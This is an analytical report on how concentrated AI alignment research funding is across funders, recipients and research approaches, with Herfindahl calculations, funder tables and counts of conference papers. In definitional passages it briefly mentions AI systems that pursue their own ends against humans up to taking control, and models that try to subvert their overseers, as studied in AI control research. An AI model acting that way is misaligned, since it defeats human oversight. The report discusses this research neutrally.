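# Is Alignment Research Funding Too Concentrated? The Evidence from Science Funding

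## What the question asks and how concentration is measured

Alignment research is technical and theoretical work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals people intend for them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes the task in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as building and deploying AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. The institute adds that the work may get harder, because methods that work on current models may not work on more capable ones that act more independently. Some alignment researchers run experiments on language models, such as training them to follow instructions or tracing the internal computations behind an answer. Others do theoretical work, such as agent foundations, one of the oldest lines of alignment research, which studies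 idealised agents mathematically.

AI safety includes alignment research, but also AI governance, security, evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do) and the training of people for the field. Researchers disagree about where the field's boundaries lie, and the disagreement has consequences for funding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, and they point out that a field's boundaries affect how its members set research priorities. The meaning of "alignment" is also unsettled. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, find that the word covers three aims: that a system reliably does what its developers want, that it does not worsen harmful social trends, and that it does not pursue ends of its own against human interests, up to taking control. These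 aims can conflict. For example, reducing a chatbot's false statements makes it more reliable, but a researcher worried about takeover might object because it also makes the system more competent. Any count of alignment approaches will therefore depend on the definition used.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay their alignment researchers from company funds. Nonprofit laboratories, university groups and government institutes do the rest of the research, and the nonprofits and academics mostly depend on outside funders. The nonprofit laboratory FAR.AI, for example, lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers that made commitments in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund's *AI Safety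 Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for public grantmaking, ranks it as the largest AI safety funder by far.

Outside money matters because it can pay for work that the companies have little reason to do. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a $7.5 million grant for outside researchers, makes this case. OpenAI thinks it is well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but concedes that the companies have no such advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. If today's dominant methods don't scale, it argues, the field will need foundational work that is "uncorrelated" with them. OpenAI is not neutral about its own grant, but the argument doesn't depend on its neutrality. Unconventional ideas have few sources of support besides outside funders, so if those funders choose projects narrowly, they could harm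 the field more than any one company would by doing the same.

### Few funders, few recipients, few approaches

People who call alignment funding "concentrated" may mean any of three things. Funder concentration is the degree to which a few donors or grantmakers provide the money or decide where it goes. Recipient concentration is the degree to which the money goes to a few people or organisations. Approach concentration is the degree to which research effort goes to a few lines of work, whoever pays for it.

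Funding can be concentrated in its sources, its recipients or the approaches it supports, and a field can be highly concentrated in one of these but not the others. Imagine three fields, each with $20 million a year. In field A, a single foundation gives $1 million to each of twenty laboratories, and every laboratory pursues a different approach. In field B, twenty foundations each give $1 million to a different laboratory, but all twenty laboratories work on the same approach. In field C, twenty foundations all give to one large institute, which runs twenty separate lines of research. Counting only funders would make field A look the most concentrated, even though it supports twenty approaches and field B supports only one.

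Danish science looks a little like field B. Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, examined nearly 20,000 competitive grants from fifteen major funders. A disproportionate share of the money went to a small elite of researchers and a few topics. Madsen and Aagaard suggest this happened because the funders had overlapping priorities, judged proposals by similar standards of excellence, and did not coordinate. Madsen drew a similar conclusion from almost 120,000 grants by 22 funders in Denmark and the United Kingdom, finding that like-minded funders can together produce more concentration than any of them intended. Adding funders to a field therefore does not by itself widen the range of approaches that get funded.

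The Alignment Project, a fund run by the AI Security Institute, is closer to field A. More than a dozen companies, charities and public bodies put money into its £27 million pool, but one process selects the projects, so the fund acts as a single funder, and a fairly eclectic one. According to the AI Security Institute, the first round drew over 800 applications, of which staff shortlisted 101; expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won grants, in fields that include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. OpenAI states that its contribution has no influence on who gets chosen.

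Funder concentration depends on both how many people give and how many decide what gets funded, and either number can be small while the other is large. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has drawn on the money of one donor, Jaan Tallinn, whom Moskovitz joined in 2026. Yet Manifund reports that around forty people can approve the fund's faster grants, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, describes the opposite problem, in which dozens of philanthropists hope to give but very few advisers can find and vet projects for them. A recruiter has good reason to stress a shortage of staff, but the distinction between donors and deciders holds whatever the true numbers are. The number of independent deciders probably affects the range of ideas that get tried more than the number of donors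 does.

Recipient concentration varies just as much between grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a single grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. By Manifund's count, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes small grants, had made 1,276 grants totalling about $9 million by November 2026, or about $7,000 each. Neither figure measures how many approaches the money supports, because a large institute may house several research programmes, and a thousand small grantees may all take similar approaches if they learned from the same syllabus.

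### The Herfindahl index and the effective number

To compare one field with another, or one year with the next, it helps to have a single number. The usual choice is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. If there are n funders and funder i supplies a share sᵢ of the money, then

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index equals 1 when one funder supplies everything and falls to 1/n when all n supply equal amounts. Its reciprocal is easier to picture:

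N = 1/H

The effective number is the number of equal-sized funders that would be as concentrated as the real, unequal ones. Suppose five funders supply 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent of a field's money. The squares of these shares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to an index of 0.415. Dividing 1 by the index gives an effective number of 2.4, so the field has five funders but is about as concentrated as one with two or three equal funders.

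The same arithmetic works for recipients and for approaches. In the invented fields all shares are equal, so the effective numbers are plain counts:

| | Effective funders | Effective recipients | Effective approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Field B | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Field C | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Squaring gives large shares most of the weight. In the five-funder example, the biggest funder accounts for 0.36 of the 0.415. This helps when records are patchy, because missing a few small donors hardly changes the result. Replacing one of the 5 percent funders with five funders of 1 percent each leaves the effective number at 2.4. An error about the biggest funder has a much larger effect. If its true share is 50 percent instead of 60, and the other four shares grow in proportion, the effective number rises to 3.0.

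The choice of what to count as one unit can matter even more. When two units with shares a and b turn out to be one, the index rises by 2ab. If a single donor stands behind both the 60 percent funder and the 20 percent funder, the index rises by 0.24 to 0.655, and the effective number drops to 1.5. This is plausible, since Moskovitz is a main source of Coefficient Giving's money and also supplies nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. With research approaches, the risk is that splitting one unit into several makes concentration look lower. Suppose the same five shares are shares of research effort, and the 60 percent share is "interpretability", the study of what goes on inside a model. A classifier who splits it into three equal sub-approaches lowers the index to 0.175 and raises the effective number to 5.7, though no researcher has changed what they do. The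 index also treats any two approaches as equally different, however similar they are, but refinements exist that take similarity into account.

There is no agreed level at which research becomes too concentrated, though competition law has one for markets. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which explains how the authorities judge mergers, uses the same index on a scale up to 10,000 and treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. That is 0.18 on the scale used here, or an effective number of about 5.6, so a market of five equal firms, which scores 2,000, counts as highly concentrated. The authorities raised the threshold in 2010 and later went back to the older one. They chose it with lost competition between sellers in mind, and a funder who pays for alignment research is not selling anything. A field with two or three effective funders would be well above the threshold,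 but that is only a reason to look closer.

### When concentration is too much

Concentration might harm research in a different way, by leaving good ideas untried. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) supplied the standard terms for discussing this problem. Exploration covers search, experiment, risk-taking and the discovery of new possibilities, while exploitation covers refinement, selection and the efficient use of what already works. A research funder explores by paying for approaches of unknown value and exploits by extending those that have already shown results, and both draw on the same budget. In March's account, an organisation that only explores ends up with many half-developed ideas and no real competence in any of them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a merely adequate method.

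March thought exploitation has an advantage over exploration. The returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later, and often benefit someone other than the organisation that explored, while exploitation gives quick and clear feedback. Each success with a familiar method also builds skill in it, which makes the next success more likely and the unfamiliar alternative less attractive. An organisation can therefore become very good at an inferior activity and never learn that a better one was available. March was writing about organisations in general, so his argument does not by itself show that a few large funders are especially prone to this.

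A test for alignment follows from the vocabulary. Funding is too concentrated if moving a marginal dollar from an established approach to an untried one would raise expected progress. Write V for expected progress, e for spending on the established approach and u for spending on the untried one. The portfolio under-explores when

∂V/∂u > ∂V/∂e

that is, when the next dollar does more good in the untried approach than the last dollar does in the established one.

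Suppose another $1 million for an established approach will almost surely yield one unit of progress, while the same sum would give a small team trying something new a 5 percent chance of yielding thirty units and otherwise nothing. The new approach has an expected gain of 1.5 units, so the money should go there. If the chance of success is only 2 percent, the expected gain falls to 0.6 units and the money should stay with the established approach. The break-even chance is one in thirty. Two sensible grantmakers could easily disagree about whether an untried idea has one chance in twenty or one in fifty, and in this example that difference alone explains why they would fund different approaches. Even at a 5 percent chance, when the new approach is the better choice, nineteen out of twenty such grants will fail, so a string of failures would not show that the funder had explored too much.

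A full estimate of V should include what people learn. An approach that fails clearly saves others from trying it, and one that partly works helps a funder decide where to put a larger sum next. The test also concerns moving money within a fixed budget. An untried approach funded with new money would face a much lower bar, since it could raise expected progress just by being better than nothing. Coefficient Giving writes that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, so moving money to a neglected idea may achieve little until a competent researcher wants to pursue it.

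An index of concentration cannot replace this test. An established approach might hold 60 percent of a field's money and still be the best use of the next dollar, perhaps because its researchers have well-designed experiments waiting for computing time. Spreading the money evenly would then slow the field down. A field could also divide its money evenly among twenty approaches, for an effective number of 20, and still leave out the one worth trying. High approach concentration is circumstantial evidence of under-exploration, since returns to a single approach usually diminish as its funding grows. Funder concentration is less direct evidence, because it can cause under-exploration only through the approaches that funders choose.

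### Evidence from other sciences

Nobody can observe the odds in the example above, so the case for or against the present portfolio has to rely on evidence about how funding arrangements have worked elsewhere. That evidence comes from metascience, the empirical study of how people fund, organise and evaluate research. A typical study compares the later work of scientists who won a certain kind of award with that of similar scientists who did not, to see whether the winners' work was more novel or influential.

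Alignment has few if any controlled studies of this sort about its own funding, and it is early to expect them. The Alignment Project announced its first grants in February 2026, according to the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. As of that September, Coefficient Giving had made most of its grants above $20 million against catastrophic risks within the previous nine months. Hardly any of that work has had time to succeed or fail. Older sciences have decades of grants, and researchers have followed up many of the results. For *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020) screened 3,567 articles and found 92 that merited close examination on whether to give much to a few scientists or less to many.

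## How concentrated the money is

No one keeps accounts for AI safety as a field, so any measure of funder concentration has to start from estimates. Manifund's November 2026 bulletin lists thirteen funders, with the amounts most of them donated in 2025 and forecasts of what each will donate in 2026. The amounts cover AI safety as a whole, not just alignment. Each share in the table is the funder's amount divided by the column total.

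| Funder | What it is | 2025, $ million | Share | 2026 (expected), $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker and adviser, mainly Tuna and Moskovitz's money | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
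| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with over a dozen donors | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
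| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small grants | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German investor Jan Beckers's fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | Platform for public grantmaking | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
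| Total | | 566.2 | | 1,852 | |

For 2025, Coefficient Giving's squared share is 0.522 and the squared shares of the other seven active funders add 0.019. The Herfindahl index is therefore 0.54, and the effective number of funders is 1.8. For 2026, the index falls to 0.33 and the effective number rises to 3.0. In both years the index is well above 0.18, the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

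The improvement between 2025 and 2026 is uncertain because almost all of it comes from five funders with no donation recorded for 2025. For the other eight, expected 2026 giving has an index of 0.51 and an effective number of 2.0, with Coefficient Giving at 70 percent. More than half of the five newcomers' money is the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, which is a guess. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological and cyber defence, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. Without the foundation, the effective number for 2026 is 2.4.

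### How far to trust the figures

Errors in Coefficient Giving's row matter most, but the choice among the available figures makes little difference. The $409 million for 2025 combines $324.3 million from a fund devoted to AI and $85.0 million from one for catastrophic risks in general. Counting only the AI fund lowers Coefficient Giving's share to 67 percent and makes the effective number 2.1. Using the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 gives 69 percent and 2.0.

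If anything, the $1 billion figure for 2026 is probably low. Manifund describes it as an allocation to catastrophic risks, which would include biosecurity, but *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the post from which Manifund appears to take the number, gives about $1 billion for AI grants alone. In September Coefficient Giving reported that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. It lists biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far this year. An AI total of $1.2 billion would lower the effective number to 2.7, while $850 million would raise it to 3.4. These sums are commitments, not yearly spending. For example, more than $70 million for the research laboratory Redwood Research covers two years, and $68 million for the data organisation Epoch AI covers three.

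Several smaller entries are even less certain. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its interests, including animal welfare. The bulletin's $40 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund comes from private communications, while Trace, a grants database from the same organisation, estimates $25 million. Manifund calls such fund-wide totals in Trace "best guesses". Some money is also counted twice, since Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, is passing much of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. These problems have little effect on measured concentration. Halving Longview's figure, a larger correction than most of these, lowers the effective number only to 2.8.

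A bigger unknown is how much of each total goes to alignment. Alignment funding is more concentrated than the table suggests if Coefficient Giving spends a larger share of its money on alignment than the other funders do, and less concentrated if it spends a smaller share. One grant is some evidence that it is more concentrated. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the alignment organisation Resolution will start with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, though it hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources later. The grant is roughly four times the whole pool of the UK's Alignment Project.

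### Donors and deciders

The table counts grantmakers, so counting by donor requires combining Moskovitz's money across them. Manifund reports that he is funding $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, while Tallinn is funding $34.10 million. A tentative list of donors to the first Lightcone Commons round included about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million from Tallinn. Adding Moskovitz's share of both rounds to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion gives him and Tuna $1,034 million, or 56 percent of the total. If each of the other funders counts as one donor, the index is 0.35 and the effective number of donors is 2.9.

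That is nearly the same as before, because $34 million is small next to a billion. The change matters more to a researcher whom Coefficient Giving has turned down, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund used to be an alternative funded by a different fortune, and now the two share a donor. The fund's own recommenders would still evaluate the researcher's work separately, but both sources would shrink if Moskovitz lost interest in the field.

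Advice to other donors has the opposite effect. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* attributes the billion to Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, and adds that dozens of other funders also take Coefficient Giving's advice. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that the organisation more than doubled the amount it directed for donors other than Good Ventures, across all causes. If it steered an extra $200 million into AI safety in 2026 on behalf of many small donors, the effective number of donors would rise to 3.5, but the effective number of grantmakers would fall to 2.7 because one organisation would be choosing more of the projects. The number of grantmakers matters more for the range of ideas tried, though it ignores differences of opinion within each organisation.

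Coefficient Giving may contain several independent decision-makers. It says a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. If it consisted of four teams that each controlled $250 million and decided independently, the effective number for 2026 would be 9.0. That is surely too high, because the teams share leaders and a common standard for what is worth funding. But the number depends heavily on where decisions are made, which outsiders cannot easily see.

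### Governments and companies

Governments put little into AI safety before 2023. Since then, Britain has given an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme of its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for a safety institute. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, with a quarter of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. The total is roughly $340 million, including the Alignment Project and smaller sums from Australia, the European Union and other American agencies such as DARPA, the defence research agency.

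Even that overstates the public contribution, because part of the Alignment Project's pool is private money, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The programmes also run over several years. If they spent $100 million a year, they would lower Coefficient Giving's 2026 share to 51 percent and raise the effective number to 3.4. Counting the whole $340 million in 2026 would raise the effective number only to 4.1. AI Forge, a newer American programme run jointly by DARPA and the NSF, is unlikely to change this soon. Manifund puts its current awards to universities at about $1.5 million each.

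The companies' own safety research could matter much more, but there is no reliable current figure for spending on it. An estimate based on headcount put the combined cost of the leading laboratories' safety teams at around $30 million a year in 2023. Those teams were small then and have grown a great deal since. Public promises are a poor guide to spending. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, then disbanded the team within a year.

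Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each employ 200 safety researchers and spend $1 million a year per researcher, including computing, for a total of $600 million a year. Adding this and the governments' $100 million a year would lower Coefficient Giving's share to 39 percent and raise the effective number to 5.2.

| Count | Largest share | Index | Effective number |
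|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, by grantmaker | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2026, by grantmaker | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 2026, only funders with 2025 donations | 70% | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| 2026, by donor | 56% | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| 2026, with governments | 51% | 0.30 | 3.4 |
| 2026, with governments and a supposed $600 million from companies | 39% | 0.19 | 5.2 |

The widest count is useful for asking who pays for safety research, but not for asking who might fund an idea that the companies have passed over, because outside researchers cannot apply for the money a company like Anthropic spends on its own staff. Public money is open to more people, but often with conditions. AI Forge, for instance, takes proposals only from American universities. For independent alignment researchers, the practical figure is probably closer to three than to five.

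### When a funder disappears

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became the field's first large funder in the second half of the 2010s. In 2022 it gave about $73 million to AI safety, compared with about $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The FTX Future Fund, which started in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had given AI safety an estimated $32 million by August.

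FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund closed. Some recipients had to return money, and people who had left jobs to start new projects found much less funding available. On these rough figures, the effective number of funders was 2.1 for the original four and 1.3 for the three that remained.

The FTX Future Fund had made funding for the field less concentrated, but it collapsed and the dominant funder survived. The collapse is often cited as a warning about depending on one source, which fits the fund's grantees better than the field as a whole. The effective number of funders measures how money is divided at one moment and doesn't show whether each source will last. A new funder protects the field only if its money is dependable and does not rise and fall with everyone else's.

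### Coefficient Giving on its own share

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, agrees that the field needs others. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and says that other funders can correct their blind spots. For example, it says that Open Philanthropy was slow to act on its view that progress in AI had made technical safety work more valuable, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was making independent grants in the meantime.

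Some of the gaps are deliberate. Good Ventures declines certain opportunities that Coefficient Giving's staff think are outstanding, and some conservative policy groups are a poor fit for it. Many of the strongest grantees also want only a minority of their money from any one source. If a grantee wants to limit Good Ventures to half its budget, each dollar from another donor allows Good Ventures to give about one more. A shortage of other donors can therefore limit an organisation's growth even when its main funder would happily give more.

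Coefficient Giving estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Taken literally, this meets the marginal-dollar test for a misallocated portfolio. But the organisation was recruiting donors for its advisory service when it published the estimate, and its clearest examples come from policy, where a group's funders affect its credibility, so the estimate is weak evidence that good alignment ideas lack funding. The admission about technical work is better evidence, because it concerns research and was not in the organisation's interest to make. Donors who respond by taking Coefficient Giving's advice add a new source of money to the field, but their funding decisions are not fully independent of Coefficient Giving's judgment.

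### Donations from AI company staff

A much larger change may come from Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of donations that depend on the stock. The company has put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more. The seven cofounders have pledged 80 percent of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but those pledges are not legally binding.

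Little of this money will reach recipients soon. Most holders cannot sell their shares for up to 180 days, the cofounders cannot sell for up to a year, and the Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for distributing its money. Employees can also leave donations in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) found that charities outside AI safety, in global health and animal welfare, are preparing for the same donors.

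Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, it would come to $1.85 billion and double the field's expected 2026 total. The effect on concentration would depend almost entirely on who chose the grants:

- If Coefficient Giving directed all the new money, the effective number of grantmakers would fall from 3.0 to 1.7.
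- If Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation directed half each, it would be 2.7.
- If thousands of donors each chose for themselves, it would be about 12.

Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, writes that the new wealth will probably flow mainly through those two organisations. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much would come. Pollard reports that Berger has also said he does not expect his organisation to have an "overwhelmingly dominant role".

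Even if the gifts came from thousands of independent donors, their value would depend on Anthropic's share price. Canelakes calculates that the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the match together lost $12 billion in value from Thursday to Monday during the first days of trading. Anthropic is not FTX, but a fall in its stock would shrink all of these gifts at once.

The donors may also share a view of the problem. People who think that alignment cannot be solved in time, or that nobody should be building frontier models, are unlikely to take a job at Anthropic. Those who join work with the company's methods every day and may come to trust them more than the alternatives. While they hold its stock, they also have a financial reason to prefer research that makes its products safer over campaigns to restrict them. If so, 2,600 donors, about half of Anthropic's staff, could fund little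 more variety than a handful of donors would.

This argument is based on who joins the company, and there is not yet much giving to check it against. Insiders also see where current methods fail, sometimes before anyone else, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreeing with its direction. Staff who agree that alignment is solvable may still disagree about how to solve it. Untried approaches are most at risk if the donors share a view and also let the same few advisers direct their money, because then neither group would add much variety.

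## How research is spread across approaches

A field with three effective funders could pursue dozens of approaches or only a couple, so measuring the spread requires counting the research itself. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) did this for 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The study examined how safety research deals with harm to Black communities and found no safety paper whose abstract mentions these communities. It also sorted every safety paper by subject, which makes it useful for measuring how concentrated research is across approaches.

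### Six years of conference papers

A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. The safety class covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control, which is somewhat broader than alignment research. Unclear cases stayed in as candidates, because a second round could remove papers but not restore them. In that round, a variant of the model followed much longer instructions and removed papers that treated safety as a side issue, leaving 2,182 of the 3,172 candidates. The model assigned each remaining paper a main line of work from a list of 19, arranged in seven groups.

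By this count, the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of those accepted, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Most of the growth came after 2023, when there were 160 safety papers. The mix of subjects changed too. The paper counts below are calculated from the shares Silva and Oduro report, so those for 2025 are approximate.

| Groups | 2020 share | 2020 papers | 2025 share | 2025 papers |
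|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 19 | 32.5% | 417 |
| Robustness and defence, alignment training, threat modelling | 18% | 6 | 60% | 770 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 6 | 0.6% | 8 |
| Oversight and value learning, governance | 9% | 3 | 7% | 87 |
| Total | | 34 | | 1,282 |

The second row combines three groups. Robustness and defence is mostly red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its failures. Alignment training covers methods such as training a model on human feedback, and threat modelling includes safeguards and tests for harmful behaviour. Silva and Oduro label the alignment training group "capability control", but it differs from AI control, which studies how to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers. AI control accounts for two papers in six years.

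More than half of safety papers in 2020 were about understanding models, but by 2025 most were about attacking or constraining them. Silva and Oduro link the change to the spread of chat models, which gave researchers something to attack and companies a reason to want defences.

The 2020 figures come from so few papers that each one accounts for three percentage points. If the model had put two of the six agent foundations papers in other groups, that approach's 2020 share would have been 12 percent instead of 18. The fall would still be large, but its exact size is uncertain. The 2025 shares are more reliable. In a check, a second language model from a different developer put 85 percent of the papers in the same group as the first. Classification errors could therefore move a share by several points, but they are unlikely to explain changes this large.

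Across the seven groups, the effective number of approaches was between 2.6 and 2.8 in 2020 and between 3.1 and 4.4 in 2025. These are ranges because the published shares are not detailed enough to give exact figures. If the three groups in the second row split their 2025 papers in the same proportions as over the whole period, the 2025 figure was about 4.2.

Conference research on safety became less concentrated while agent foundations almost disappeared from it. Interpretability's fall from 56 to 33 percent lowered the Herfindahl index by about 0.21, and the near-disappearance of agent foundations lowered it by another 0.03. When a small approach shrinks, the index falls slightly, even if that approach was the only one of its kind. Checking whether untried ideas are being neglected therefore requires looking at the small shares directly.

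### How the answer depends on the count

For all six years combined, the effective number is 4.1 for the seven groups and 4.9 for the 19 lines of work. Three lines (interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training) make up 72 percent of the papers, so splitting the rest more finely raises the effective number only a little.

The answer is very different if recent technical work, excluding evaluations, is split much more finely into 62 lines, with separate entries for data filtering, data poisoning and data quality. Across 589 papers selected to illustrate those lines, the effective number is about 40. That is surely too high as a measure of effort, because anyone who selects papers to represent a field will pick a few for even the smallest line. Rough estimates of staff are much more uneven, with 100 to 200 full-time researchers trying to reverse-engineer the mechanisms inside models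 and three working on the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned.

The results also depend on how safety is defined. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition that includes robustness and uncertainty in ordinary machine learning systems. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 papers in their collection that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. In their first round, they classed only 27 percent of these as safety and nearly two-thirds as reliability or general machine learning. An older review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), used an even broader definition. It covered 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found up to November 2023, and their most common concern was noisy data and outliers. The least common of the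 eight concerns was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an agent would let people correct it. Under that definition, the work closest to agent foundations was already a small part of safety research before the recent boom.

Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, which probably distorts their counts more than the classification does. They found two papers on AI control in six years, but researchers have published at least 22 recently. Silva and Oduro may have classified some of the missing papers under other headings, such as red-teaming, but many probably never went through a conference's main track. Theorists also publish much of their work on online forums. The counts therefore show what machine learning conferences accept. Reviewers there tend to expect experiments, and 94 percent of the safety papers rely on automated metrics.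 The true share of agent foundations in 2025 was probably above 0.6 percent, though it would take a great deal of uncounted work to bring it back to 18 percent.

### Papers against grants

The number of preprints has grown similarly. A search for safety-specific phrases, counting each paper once, finds 351 preprints from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025. A separate search for interpretability preprints, defined fairly strictly to leave out general explainability, finds 69 from 2021 and 657 from 2025.

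Grants are spread differently. Seventy-nine itemised public and philanthropic grants recorded up to mid-2026 total $764 million. Only $1.04 million of this is labelled as interpretability, compared with $97 million for evaluations. Interpretability has about 37 times as many preprints as would be expected from its grants at the field's average number of papers per dollar. Agent foundations and scalable oversight (research on supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check) have fewer preprints than would be expected from their grants.

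The figures are weak, and the one for interpretability is hard to believe. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records a single award of $16.6 million and lists at least six academics under interpretability alone. A few such grants would exceed the recorded total. If the figures were accurate, they would suggest that funders have neglected the most popular approach and been generous to an unpopular one, which would count against the usual worry about philanthropic money.

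Several things make the comparison unreliable:

- Records are far more complete for recent years than for early ones, so some of the apparent growth comes from better record-keeping.
- The preprint counts depend on the words in the search. "Interpretability" by itself catches most of general machine learning, and "agent foundations" misses older work that did not use the term.
- About $326 million, or 43 percent of the money, went to building the field through institutes, fellowships and smaller funds, and another $84 million has no specific line of work attached. More than half the total therefore says nothing about approaches.
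- Company spending is missing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for a good deal of interpretability research themselves, and investors put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

The last omission could account for most of the gap. If companies already pay for interpretability, a philanthropist has good reason to fund theory instead, since there is less commercial demand for it. A low ratio of grants to papers may then mean that funders are sensibly supporting work that companies fund less. Nobody can tell whether this is the case without company budgets broken down by subject.

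### How calls for proposals steer topics

By announcing what they want to fund, funders influence which approaches researchers pursue before any project is chosen. The title of the 2022 award limited it to projects "working with deep learning systems", which ruled out most agent foundations research.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, with more available if the applications were good enough. Open Philanthropy starred eight areas it was especially eager to support, four of them in adversarial machine learning, which tests models by attacking them. It put a dagger on three areas where applications had to meet a high bar: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid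 those with daggers and ideally choose one with a star.

This advice would affect even researchers who never received a grant. Someone with one idea for a red-teaming project and another for a new theory would sensibly submit the first. Open Philanthropy would then see few proposals for new theories and might conclude that few people had any. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains gaps in the field mainly by a lack of promising applications. That may well be right, since many of the gaps it lists are in policy and security, which had no dagger discouraging applications. For moonshots, though, the funder's advice would be partly responsible for any shortage of applications.

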